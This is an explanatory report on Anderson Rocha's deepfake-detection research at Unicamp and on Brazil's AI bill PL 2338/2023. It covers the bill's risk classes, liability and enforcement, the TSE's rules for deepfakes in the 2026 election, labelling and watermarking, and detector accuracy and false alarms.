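# Anderson Rocha and Brazil's AI bill PL 2338/2023

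## Rocha's work and what the bill proposes

Anderson Rocha is a Brazilian computer scientist who works in digital forensics, determining whether photographs, videos and scanned documents are authentic. He teaches at the University of Campinas (Unicamp), a public university in São Paulo state, and runs Recod.ai, an artificial intelligence laboratory there. PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) is Brazil's main proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, has had it since March 2025.

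Rocha's work and the bill overlap on synthetic content, meaning images, video, audio or text that AI has generated or substantially altered. The bill has a clause on labelling such content, and Rocha builds software that tries to recognise it whether or not it is labelled. No direct statement by him about the bill has been found.

### Rocha and Recod.ai

Rocha directed Unicamp's Institute of Computing from 2019 to 2023, according to *Anderson de Rezende Rocha*, a profile kept by FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation. He has spent most of his career at Unicamp. He took his first degree at the Federal University of Lavras in 2003, then a master's (2006) and a doctorate (2009) at Unicamp, with a research stay in Colorado Springs during the doctorate. He became a full professor in 2022, according to a second FAPESP profile. His Unicamp page, *Anderson Rocha*, lists his subject as artificial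 intelligence and digital forensics, and describes an interest in "how AI can defend truth in the age of synthetic realities".

The laboratory's name is short for Reasoning for Complex Data. Rocha (2025), in *Disinformation Detection*, a set of slides for a workshop on deepfakes, put its size at about 350 collaborators worldwide and called it one of the largest and most productive in Latin America. That is his own description, and collaborators are not the same thing as staff. (A deepfake is synthetic content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not.)

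Rocha's research has followed two lines, which Forensic Focus' *Brazilian Digital Forensics Lab Fights Faked Evidence* described when Microsoft gave him a research fellowship. One is spoofing, in which someone tries to fool a fingerprint reader or face recognition system. The other is forgery, in which someone fakes the image itself. The article gives the example of a photograph that shows a man pulling off his mask after a bank robbery. Whether he goes to jail may depend on whether the picture is real.

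One of the first cases Rocha analysed was a file on Dilma Rousseff, later Brazil's president, that supposedly came from the Dops, the political police of the military dictatorship. Rocha and his colleague Siome Klein Goldenstein showed that the file was fake, as he recalled in an interview with Unicamp's newspaper. By the time of that interview, well before today's image generators, his group had developed four techniques that used AI and computer vision to find inconsistencies in doctored photographs and documents, often ones that the eye and older methods miss.

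An examiner in a case like Rousseff's gives an opinion on one document, after the fact. PL 2338/2023 would instead place duties in advance on whoever develops or uses an AI system, and the extent of those duties would depend on what the system is for.

### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

In 2022, the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a law on AI. Its final report was more than 900 pages long and included a draft bill. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, according to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. Miriam Wimmer, an ANPD director, had sat on the commission. The agency saw early on that the bill overlapped with its existing work under the data protection law, particularly on individual rights and the classification of high-risk systems.

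On 15 August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, to examine the proposal. Its rapporteur, the member who studies a bill and writes the version that colleagues vote on, was Senator Eduardo Gomes. He also had to deal with many other AI bills. One, from the Chamber, had ten articles, mostly principles and guidelines. Another, according to a later opinion by Gomes, proposed rules for using AI to reproduce the images and voices of dead people. A version of his report on the Senate's website also included a proposal, which Gomes lists as an amendment to the Penal Code, for heavier penalties when someone uses AI to alter a person's image or voice in crimes such as defamation. The committee therefore had more than one proposal on manipulated media before it, though the bill it produced covers AI in general.

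The committee put off its vote in July 2024, held a further hearing in September, and approved Gomes's text on 5 December. The full Senate approved it five days later. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill's passage, shows that Gomes accepted 27 amendments in full and more than 50 in part, and incorporated them into a substitute, a complete replacement for Pacheco's text. Senators then offered 45 more amendments for the floor debate. They withdrew 14, and the Senate rejected the other 31.

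Four senators voted against the substitute: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) wrongly calls the vote unanimous. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

### Risk classes and duties

Commentary on the bill from 2023 and much of 2024 describes a different text from the one the Senate passed, but the basic design stayed the same. *Senado aprova Projeto de Lei que regulamenta uso de IA no Brasil* (2024), a law firm's note written two days after the vote, points out that the final version kept the risk-based approach, in which the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. Risk is judged by the effect on human life and fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato (2024) reported. The same face-matching software could therefore fall into different classes depending on who uses it and for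 what.

The bill would prohibit systems in its highest risk category, excessive risk. Tersandro Vilela, writing in BSB Capital, gives the example of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Article 13 lists the prohibited systems. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, interprets the bill as allowing prohibitions to be added to this list but not removed. One item directly concerns synthetic content, banning systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material.

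Pacheco's 2023 text banned fewer uses of AI. It prohibited harmful subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. It classified software that estimates how likely a person is to commit a crime as high-risk, so police could have used it under conditions. The Senate banned such software, and Vilela mentions crime prediction alongside autonomous weapons.

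The bill would allow high-risk systems, subject to added duties. Health is one of the sectors this class covers, so it includes software that helps doctors make a diagnosis. Vilela summarises the duties as strict requirements on transparency, safety and human supervision. The most demanding in practice is probably the impact assessment. The organisation responsible would have to work out how the system could harm people's rights, record what it is doing to reduce that harm, and keep the assessment up to date. People affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation of its decision, contest it, and have a human review it. The 2023 text offered similar rights without limiting them to high-risk systems.

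Vilela counts two further levels, medium and low, which matter much less because the prohibitions and heavy duties apply to the top two. A spam filter would presumably be low-risk, but it would still have to follow general rules, such as the one against unlawful discrimination.

The Senate loosened the original bill's rules for deciding which class a system belongs to. Pacheco's text required every supplier to carry out a preliminary assessment before putting a system on the market. The approved text treats that assessment as good practice for most systems and makes it compulsory mainly for general-purpose and generative ones. If a company skips the assessment and its system is high-risk, the high-risk duties still apply, but the regulator may take longer to find out than it would have under Pacheco's text.

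Another late change is more relevant to Rocha's field. An earlier draft included risk to information integrity, free expression and the democratic process among the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk. Gomes removed this criterion at the opposition's request, along with a second reference to information integrity, Brasil de Fato reported. An interviewee in that report described the deletion as a concession needed to get the text approved, and thought it might be harmless because information integrity remains one of the bill's founding principles.

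That may be optimistic, because a founding principle helps a court or regulator interpret the law, whereas a classification test decides whether the added duties apply at all. A tool for making political deepfakes would now have to qualify as high-risk on other grounds. It could still fall under the labelling clause, which does not depend on that classification.

### Who would enforce it

The 2023 text left the choice of a supervisory authority to the executive branch, while the approved text names the ANPD. The ANPD would coordinate a new National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), which includes other public bodies. Gomes proposed such a system on 24 April 2024, and ANPD (2024) backed a similar "hybrid" system in May. In a hybrid system, sector regulators, such as those for health or banking, stay in charge of AI in their own fields, while the ANPD coordinates them and covers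 whatever no sector regulator does. Penalties would include fines of up to 50 million reais per violation, or 2% of a company's revenue.

PL 2338/2023 may not itself create the SIA. Jornal Empresas e Negócios describes a companion bill from the government that would do so. The government probably proposed a separate bill because, under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose laws that create executive bodies or give them new functions, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. If the companion bill is needed, the rules on risk and the system for enforcing them depend on separate bills.

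Business opinion on the whole scheme is mixed. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais state, complains that the lack of a specific law leaves companies uncertain, and wants clear rules that leave room for innovation. The article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios argues that the Senate's text, if unchanged, could make the law less predictable.

### The bill in the Chamber

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, ordered a special committee on the bill in May 2025. Luísa Canziani became its chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur (Congresso em Foco, 2025). Such a committee normally has 40 plenary sessions to finish its work, but the Chamber can extend that. The committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), set out hearings first, then Ribeiro's report, then a debate and a vote. The hearings went more or less to schedule. Data Privacy Brasil (2025),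 a research organisation, counted 12 between 20 May and 30 September.

In early June 2026 Motta still aimed for a committee vote by 9 June and a vote of the full Chamber by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still drafting the report and Motta wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). The Senate's agreement matters because if the Chamber amends a bill that began in the Senate, the amendments go back to the Senate, which can reject them.

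By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October general elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) described companies that still had no AI law to follow but faced the AI rules that the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which regulates campaigns, was already applying to the 2026 race. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)).

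No committee report or vote on PL 2338/2023 is known as of early December 2026, though one could have taken place since October without attracting much notice. The Senate's text of December 2024 appears to be the only version that either house has passed. The "big tech" vote in the news in November concerns a different bill, which would give Cade, the competition authority, more power over large digital platforms. Vilanova (2026), in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*, reported on 17 November that Motta expected that vote to slip to the following week.

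## What Rocha has said about the bill, accountability and research

Rocha gave interviews about deepfakes while Congress was working on PL 2338/2023, but he has made no known public statement about the bill, who should pay when an AI system causes harm, or how regulation affects research. The closest is a sentence in a paper he wrote with nine other people.

### Rocha on law and responsibility

*The Age of Synthetic Realities* (Cardenuto, Yang and colleagues, 2023) dates from June 2023, a month after Pacheco introduced the bill. It surveys how people make and detect synthetic images, video, audio and text. It ends by calling for a joint effort by governments, society and researchers, and suggests that "possible explorations might lie in regulatory acts", education and better detection methods. The suggestion doesn't specify a law, a country or who any rules should apply to. Rocha, the last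 of the ten authors, presumably agreed with it, but it is weak evidence of what he thinks about any particular bill.

In the introduction, Cardenuto and colleagues discuss the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. They describe the pause as a way to let legal and ethical thinking catch up, but prefer what they call a more pragmatic course, in which societies carefully embrace the technology and adapt fast. This view on delaying research so that the law can catch up does not apply to PL 2338/2023, which proposes no pause.

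When journalists interview Rocha, he mostly talks about what the person receiving a video can do. In *Deepfake* (2023), an article in the research foundation's magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, he warned that many apps store large amounts of user data that could end up training deepfake software. He advised people to be suspicious of everything that arrives through social networks and to check where it came from. On 8 July 2026, he told Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state outlet, that people need tools for checking content online (Acácio, 2026, *O fim do jogo para as deepfakes?*). He wants a WhatsApp filter that users could click to be warned if something looks fake, and his group was building a first version for scams such as false lovers and invented relatives in need of money. The legal concern in that article comes from Nunes Marques, the president of the TSE, who feared that a deepfake released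 just before a runoff would reach millions of voters before any judge could rule.

Rocha was speaking as a forensic scientist about forensic tools, so this does not mean that he wants users, rather than companies, to carry the burden.

In the 2023 interview, Rocha discussed clips of *Jornal Nacional*, Brazil's main television news programme, that someone had doctored to reverse the results of an election poll. He thought the clips might be deepfakes but said the important thing was knowing they were fake. Bruno Sartori, who makes synthetic media commercially, told Pesquisa FAPESP that he thought someone had only cut and reordered the audio. Rocha did not connect the clips to the bill, but if Sartori was right, a law on AI would not cover them, even if they caused harm.

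His talks are technical too. In the slides for his 2025 deepfake workshop, Rocha answers the question "What can we do?" with stronger detection methods and the search for traces that earlier detectors missed. His page for prospective hosts, Unicamp's *Speaking & Advisory*, lists six topics, including AI as an engine of business growth and how to fight back against manipulation, but none about regulation. The page also mentions audiences at the United Nations, in governments and in police forces, and it offers strategic advice, which might not leave a public record.

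### Hearings and consultations

Rocha is not among the listed speakers at the CTIA hearings of 19 and 31 October 2023. He is also not among the four participants listed in the Senado Federal minutes for the commission of jurists' panel on civil liability on 13 May 2022: Anderson Schreiber, Caitlin Mulholland, Nelson Rosenvald and Gisela Sampaio. Schreiber, a jurist at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, and Mulholland are among the first 20 names in Governo do Brasil's member list for the federal government's working group on deepfakes, but Rocha is not.

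These are very few records, given that Gomes, the Senate rapporteur, told one hearing that there had already been hundreds of public hearings on AI regulation. One CTIA session covered risk-based rules and liability, among other subjects. Rocha may have spoken at another CTIA session, at one of the dozen hearings of the Chamber's special committee, or at the TSE's hearings on its election rules. The TSE would have been a natural place for him to speak. In The Dialogue's *Q&A with Natalia Paiva*, Paiva describes Brazil's approach as led by the courts, with electoral judges pushing accountability.

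Rocha may also have contributed to *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, which the AI working group of the Brazilian Academy of Sciences (Academia Brasileira de Ciências) published in November 2023. He is an affiliate member of the academy, according to his Unicamp page, but whether he took part in the working group is unknown.

Searching the transcripts for Rocha's full name helps avoid confusing him with Schreiber, with Anderson Soares of the Federal University of Goiás, or with Antonio Augusto de Aragão Rocha, a computer scientist at another university.

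### Liability, research and sandboxes in the bill

Pacheco's 2023 text had its own liability rules. The supplier or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk system would have been strictly liable for any harm the system caused, so the victim would have had to prove the damage and its cause, but not fault. For all other systems, the text presumed fault and left the company to disprove it.

The Senate dropped this scheme in favour of existing law. The approved text is easier on companies than the 2023 text, and its results are less predictable. Consumer cases follow the Consumer Defence Code, which already makes suppliers strictly liable for most defects. Other cases follow the Civil Code and any special legislation. A judge would decide which liability regime applies by considering how autonomous and how risky the system is, and whether the parties already have their own regime. The judge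 would also have to shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the victim is in a much weaker position, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult.

The bill would exempt the investigation, testing and development of AI systems "before their market deployment", according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, which analyses the text that went to the Senate floor. Researchers would still have to obey consumer, environmental and data protection law. A separate clause would let research institutions, museums and libraries run automated analysis on copyrighted works without infringing copyright, if they have lawful access and no commercial purpose. A laboratory that trains detectors on large collections of photographs would benefit from both provisions.

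A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, under relaxed rules, of a product close to real use. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Para filtrar as faces da IA* (2023) explains that the European version lets start-ups test their systems without facing sanctions or fines, and that Pacheco's text provided for something similar. The Senate kept the idea but also kept participants liable for any harm their experiments cause to others, so victims could still sue even though the sandbox would protect participants from the regulator.

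### A police detector: the author's analysis

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory at Unicamp builds a deepfake detector, and the São Paulo police later use it to assess a video in a criminal case. The reading of the bill here is this report's, not Rocha's. University work of this kind does attract state users. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that Rocha took part in Semantic Forensics, a US Department of Defense programme to develop tools that automatically detect manipulated images and video.

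The research exemption applies while the laboratory is designing and testing the detector, but so does data protection law. A face-based detector needs many faces. Rocha and colleagues in Hong Kong tested one on 112,000 faces, half real and half manipulated. The laboratory would need a legal basis for using the real faces.

The handover to the police is harder to classify. The exemption probably ends once the police put the detector's score in the file of an open case, because it covers research and testing, and an officer judging live evidence is doing neither. If they tried the detector on closed cases where they already knew the answer, that would still be testing. A lawyer could argue that the detector stays exempt because a professor giving a police force free software is not "market deployment", but the Senate's definition of a developer includes those who supply a system free of charge.

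Once in use, the detector would probably be high-risk. Pacheco's list of high-risk uses included systems that authorities use to assess the credibility of evidence while investigating offences, and the Senate's text appears to keep that item. The item is badly drafted. It refers to "administrative" authorities and goes on, without a break, to predicting crimes from personal profiles, so the police could argue that it does not cover a tool for checking video. Another item covers systems that help judicial authorities investigate facts, which might include the detector if a judge relied on it. The same software would presumably not be high-risk inside Rocha's proposed WhatsApp filter, because it would only warn the user.

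If the detector is high-risk, someone has to assess its impact on people's rights and a human has to supervise it. The defendant could also ask for an explanation of the result, which may be the hardest duty to meet. Cardenuto and colleagues complain that many deepfake detectors cannot show how they reach a decision, and that this limits their practical use. They want software to analyse content before human experts authenticate it, and they want people to be able to understand the software's decisions. A police force that worked this way, with a forensic examiner who checks the score against other traces and signs the report, would already be doing much of what the bill requires.

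Suppose the detector labels a video fake when it is genuine and supports a man's alibi, and the man loses his job when the police name him as a suspect. He would most likely sue the state of São Paulo. Brazil's constitution makes public bodies liable for harm their agents cause, even without proof of fault, and the Senate's text keeps that rule. (If a judge had ordered him jailed, the claim would be harder, since Brazilian courts are reluctant to make the state pay for judicial decisions.) The state might then try to recover the money from Unicamp, itself a public body, if the laboratory had hidden a known weakness, or from an officer who had ignored a written warning never to rely on the score alone. The researcher who wrote the code is fairly well protected, because the Supreme Court requires victims to sue the public body rather than the individual official.

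Much therefore depends on what the laboratory writes at the handover about which kinds of video it tested, how badly compression affects the results, and what the score does not mean.

The man might still lose. Cristina Godoy, a law professor at the University of São Paulo (USP), studied 2,300 lawsuits in the São Paulo state court over bank loans approved by face recognition. In 90% of them, the customer did not recognise the loan. She told Pesquisa FAPESP that the court usually sided with the banks because it considered the technology a safe substitute for a signature. Godoy disagrees, and points out that customers often cannot find out which company supplied the system or how it decides. A defendant facing a detector's score could have the same problem. The bill's rule on shifting the burden of proof would help the man in a claim for damages, but it would not settle in the criminal case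 whether the video was real.

### Do the duties slow research?

Fabio Cozman, who coordinates USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence, has made the best argument that very restrictive rules might stop Brazilians from developing the technology at home. He told Pesquisa FAPESP in 2023 that the country would then end up importing it. Fernando Filgueiras, a political scientist at the Federal University of Goiás, added in the same article that large foreign corporations are better prepared for possible sanctions than small Brazilian firms, but neither he nor Cozman offered figures.

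Cozman was talking about the 2023 text, which lacked the general research exemption. The exemption makes his argument much weaker for work that stays in the laboratory, but the argument still has force when a laboratory hands a tool to the police. A university group with a working detector but no compliance staff might decide that supplying it is not worth an impact assessment and the risk of a lawsuit, and publish a paper instead. The police would then buy a foreign product, whose maker could afford the lawyers and might be less willing to let a Brazilian court examine the software.

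Bruno Bioni, who directs Data Privacy Brasil, makes the opposite case. He sat on the commission of jurists, so he is defending a design he helped to draft. In *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, his organisation argues that rights and responsibilities give everyone legal certainty, and that opponents of the bill use the supposed conflict with innovation as a rhetorical tool. It also mocks their arguments by having ChatGPT play a lobbyist against any AI law, which proves nothing. The point about certainty is stronger, and FIEMG, which represents industry, also writes of business sectors that depend on clear guidelines for using AI. For the detector, certainty would mean that the police know what to demand from a laboratory before they rely on its software, and that the laboratory knows when it has done enough.

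Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025), in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, also question how sincere the industry's objections are. They recall that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other executives had asked the US Congress for preventive regulation two years earlier, and even for an agency to license AI models. They think the executives later changed their tone partly because the industry had grown closer to the Trump administration. That is a fair point against American technology companies, but not against Cozman, who runs a university research centre.

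The certainty argument seems the stronger of the two for a detector built at a public university, as long as somebody pays for the compliance work. In 2023, Godoy doubted that the sandboxes would work well without a budget and a decision about which areas of AI to support. She also noted that the European proposal, unlike Brazil's, provided for an assessment of how the rules would affect small and medium-sized companies.

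## Labelling and detecting synthetic content

People need a detector when a video has no reliable mark of its origin. The labelling clause in PL 2338/2023 would require AI systems to add such a mark. Brazil has already tried mandatory labels on a smaller scale, under the TSE's rules for the 2026 election campaign.

### Labels, provenance data and detectors

A label can be a notice that viewers see, such as "made with AI" in the corner of a video, or a mark that only software can read. Either the company that runs the generator adds it automatically or the person who posts the content adds it by hand. Someone who wants to deceive viewers won't add a label, and anyone can crop out a visible notice.

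A watermark is harder to remove because the generator hides it in the pixels. A 2023 survey by Cardenuto, Rocha and colleagues describes neural networks that change an image too slightly for a viewer to notice, in a pattern meant to survive compression and cropping. One method for watermarking text sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and steers the model towards the green ones, so anyone who knows the sorting rule can detect the watermark by counting green words. This works badly where the wording can hardly vary, as in a set phrase.

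Provenance data is a record of a file's origin and edits. The camera or editing program has to write the record, and every app that later handles the file has to preserve it. A messaging service might remove the record when it compresses a video, with no intent to deceive anyone. Even an intact record doesn't show whether the filmed scene was staged.

A detector needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, so it can work on fakes that nobody labelled. But it gives only an estimate, and forgers can find ways to evade it. Cardenuto and colleagues describe one team that redesigned an image generator to stop it leaving a telltale checkerboard pattern, which reduced a detector's accuracy from 92% to 12%. Another team copied the noise of real cameras onto synthetic images, which then passed as photographs.

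### The bill's clause and the working group's changes

Article 19 of the bill would require AI systems that can generate synthetic content to include an identifier in that content. People could use the identifier to check whether the content is authentic, or to trace its origin and later changes. A company's obligations would depend on the state of the technology and the context, and regulations would set the details. A film that did not risk spreading false information could disclose its synthetic content in the credits or metadata. The article does not specify whether the identifier must be visible to viewers.

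The wording of the bill's labelling duty covers any generator, but the duty sits among the measures for high-risk systems. Secretaria de Políticas Digitais' *Relatório Grupo de Trabalho Deepfakes*, the report of the federal working group on deepfakes, concludes that only high-risk systems would have to comply. Most popular generators would then not be covered, because the bill defines high risk by use in particular sectors. A tool for political deepfakes could be exempt from the labelling duty as well as the high-risk duties.

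A court might read the article more broadly, because a special rule for films makes little sense if the article covers only software for fields such as health or policing. Still, it would be safer for Congress to move the article to the part of the bill on general-purpose and generative AI, as the group suggests.

The secretariat, a digital policy office within the presidency, set up the group in May 2025. The report offers several drafts on most points and then gives the secretariat's choice. On labelling, the secretariat wants content to carry an easily visible label, a machine-readable identifier, and a cryptographic signature or similar technology that lets the public check a file's origin. The regulator could grant exemptions. Another paragraph would require the identifier to record whether a person shown in the content, or their heirs, had consented. Satire and criticism of public figures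 would be exempt.

Labels do little to help a woman whose fake nude is circulating. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "undress" women and girls in public photographs. The secretariat would therefore require developers to obtain the consent of anyone shown in a sexual image and to identify the user. A company that could not verify consent would have to block the image. The secretariat would also ban any system that makes it possible to create sexual images of children, whereas the Senate's text bans only systems made for that purpose.

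One of the group's drafts would have required social networks and messaging services to detect AI-made content and flag it to users. The secretariat did not adopt this draft because it preferred amendments throughout the bill to a single article on deepfakes. The secretariat's own text requires AI applications to label the content but does not cover the social networks where most people see it.

### The TSE's rules in the 2026 campaign

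By 2024, the TSE had amended its propaganda rules to ban deepfakes in election campaigns. Its rules for 2026 also set penalties and required campaigns to disclose AI-generated content, according to DW's *Eleições* (2026). A campaign could therefore use an AI-generated backdrop if it disclosed this, but labelling a prohibited deepfake would not make it lawful. Coutinho's *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (2026) reported that the TSE judge Floriano de Azevedo Marques called in June for preventive measures against deepfakes.

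The court was still settling the scope of the ban during the campaign. It decided that AI content counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording and is meant to alter a person's image or voice. The ban also applies only to campaign propaganda, according to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2 September 2026). An obvious cartoon of a candidate would presumably be allowed.

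Ferreira (2026), in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*, reported a less obvious case, in which AI-generated "voters" announced their choice for president and drew 7.4 million views. Since these voters do not exist, no real person could complain that their face was used without permission. It may also be hard to tell whether a campaign or a supporter made such a video.

The best evidence on compliance comes from VigIA, a monitoring project of the fact-checking agency Lupa. It analysed 920 election posts that used AI and classed 554 as deepfakes, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026), published two days before the first round. Only 371 of the 920 posts, about 40%, carried a label, according to Meio News' *Deepfakes circulam nas redes durante campanha eleitoral mesmo com proibição* (2026). Agência Brasil's *Mesmo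 proibidos, deepfakes tomam conta das redes antes da eleição* (2026) noted that ordinary users had posted a large share of the material.

The true share of labelled posts may well be lower than 40%, since a monitoring project misses fakes that nobody recognises, and those are unlikely to have labels. Some of the labels may also result more from the platforms' own policies than from the TSE's rules. Lupa's count of 554 deepfakes is not a count of violations, because the court's ban covers only propaganda.

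Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) reports 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020. The 356% increase in 2026 could reflect more deepfakes, more complaints or both. Mata, a technology columnist, thinks the TSE wrote the right rule but left its enforcement to users clicking the "report" button (*O deepfake mais importante do Brasil avisou que era deepfake*, 2026). The VigIA count is consistent with that view, though it can't show whether any deepfake changed a vote.

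### Rocha's remarks and his first face detector

Rocha has made no known statement of his own about labels. The closest is a passage in the 2023 survey, which says watermarks might work for established commercial services such as the image generator Midjourney, but would probably see little use in open-source models that a community trains and distributes. The passage is about whether watermarks are practical, and the survey briefly suggests "regulatory acts" without mentioning labels.

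Rocha's own remarks are about detection. Many detectors look for flaws that a particular program is known to leave, such as badly synchronised lips. He told Pesquisa FAPESP that these flaws are much harder to identify "if we do not know what deepfake software was used", and that new applications keep appearing. In the same interview, he warned about apps that store user data and ranked suspicion of social networks above software as a defence.

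Kong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Detect and Locate*, a paper Rocha co-wrote, tried to avoid relying on known programs. The method has three main steps:

1. The software estimates a noise map of the image. A pasted or generated face can leave faint irregularities, for example around its edge, that do not match the rest of the picture.
2. It also produces a segmentation map, which divides the image into regions and gives what the researchers call semantic clues. Rocha's examples of semantic flaws are errors in colour, texture or shape.
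3. It combines both kinds of clue to decide whether the face is fake, and marks the regions that someone probably altered. It can tell a replaced face from one where only the mouth, eyes or hair changed.

The team tested this detector on 112,000 faces, with fakes from four deepfake programs. Rocha said the software was right 88% of the time on low-resolution videos and 95% on higher-resolution ones. A journal published the results in April 2022, before today's video generators existed, so they are weak evidence of how well the software would work now. Rocha said the next step was to test it on fakes from more programs.

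### The detector for unseen deepfakes

The detector that Rocha discussed with Sputnik Brasil in July 2026 comes from *Open-Set Deepfake Detection* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2024; later revised). Rocha is the seventh of eight authors. The first author works at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, so "the Unicamp detector" is shorthand for an international project.

The team first tested three older detectors on unfamiliar collections of videos. The detectors rarely flagged real faces as fake, but they missed many fakes. Real faces look similar across collections, whereas each forgery method leaves its own "style". The team therefore tried to train its detector to recognise a wider range of fakes than its examples covered.

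It did this by mixing styles. Inside the network, a face is a large set of numbers, and the style of a fake is their average and spread. During training, the software replaces a fake's style with a weighted blend of that style and the style of a fake made with another method. If the two averages were 2 and 6, and the first had a weight of 75%, the new average would be 3. This lets the network train on fakes that no program has produced. The styles of real faces are not mixed, and training makes the numbers for real faces more like each other and less like those for fakes. On one collection not used in training, mixing styles cut the share of missed fakes from about 31% to 23%.

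The best version builds on CLIP, a large image model already trained on pictures and text. The researchers kept CLIP's 303 million parameters fixed and trained 2.9 million new ones. Some of these compare each point with its neighbours, which brings out odd edges and textures, and others relate distant parts of the face. Because so few parameters are trained, updating the detector for a new forgery program takes less computation.

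The researchers trained the detector on real videos and four types of manipulation, then tested it on six collections not used in training. Its average AUC for whole videos was 90.17%, which means that, given one fake and one authentic video at random, it would rate the fake as more suspicious about 90% of the time. Its average equal error rate was 16.72%. When set so that the two error rates are equal, it would wrongly flag about one authentic video in six and miss about one fake in six.

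The AUC varied widely between collections, from 99.6% on the easiest to 80.7% on the hardest. A rival detector averaged 89.6% and did better on three of the six collections. In a separate test, the researchers trained the detector on three types of manipulation and tried it on the fourth. It was right on 82.1% of lightly compressed images and 70.5% of heavily compressed ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. The lower figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy on videos that people forward on WhatsApp.

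Acácio, who interviewed Rocha for Sputnik Brasil, reported 90% success on unknown data. That figure appears to be the AUC, so it doesn't mean that 90% of verdicts are correct. Rocha said he hoped to halve the remaining 10% within six months to a year, and to make the program light enough to run on phones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a much better detector would raise many false alarms if fakes are rare. If it correctly classified 95% of fakes and 95% of authentic videos, then among 10,000 videos, of which 100 were fake, it would flag about 95 fakes and 495 authentic videos.

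| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Authentic videos | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All videos | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct. At its average equal error rate, the new detector would flag about 83 fakes and 1,655 authentic videos, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. If half the videos were fake, as in the 2022 test, 95% of the first detector's flags would be correct. Rocha's proposed WhatsApp filter would fall somewhere in between, because people would mostly use it to check videos they already doubted. A version that scanned every video automatically would raise far more false alarms.

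Cardenuto and colleagues recommend combining several methods. If a second detector, equally accurate but with unrelated errors, checked the 590 flagged videos, it would also flag about 90 fakes and, mistakenly, 25 authentic videos. About 78% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the gain would be smaller, since heavy compression can mislead both detectors on the same video.

### Would mandatory labels work?

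Mandatory labels are meant to let people know what is synthetic before it misleads them. This works only if makers comply, the labels survive sharing, viewers heed them, and people don't assume that everything without a label is true.

Compliance was poor in the VigIA sample, and a forger who runs an open-source model at home can leave out the watermark. But the working group points out that a few companies dominate the main deepfake tools. If those companies labelled everything automatically, ordinary users would have to remove a label instead of remembering to add one. This would help with careless users, but would do little to stop fraudsters like those behind a 2025 video in which the footballer Paulo Henrique Ganso appeared to offer free club shirts. Fans who followed the link had to give personal data and pay for delivery.

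Celina Bottino, a project director at the technology institute ITS Rio, argues that a law against deepfakes would not solve the problem because people find ways to remove identifiers. She makes this argument in *Aplicação e implicações da IA nas eleições e na disseminação de informações*, an ITS Rio presentation lodged with the Senate, and prefers campaigns that teach people to look critically at online content. Her point about removal is a stronger objection to labels than to a ban, since a banned deepfake stays illegal after someone removes its label. The secretariat would respond by using several marks at once, so that one may remain if another is lost. Congress could also punish removal, as a US bill that Bottino lists would. Neither measure would stop a determined forger, but most people who forward a video are not trying to remove labels.

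There is much less evidence on whether viewers heed labels. VigIA's figures cover how many posts had a label, but not how many people noticed it or changed their minds. Cardenuto and colleagues expect people in general to keep falling for disinformation because of cognitive biases. A machine-readable mark could still help, because it doesn't need an attentive viewer. A social network could use it to show a warning, and a fact-checker could use it to confirm a fake sooner. Cristina Tardáguila, who founded Lupa, told Pesquisa FAPESP that speed matters because false content spreads while journalists are still checking it. But the networks would have to read the marks, and the secretariat's labelling text does not require them to.

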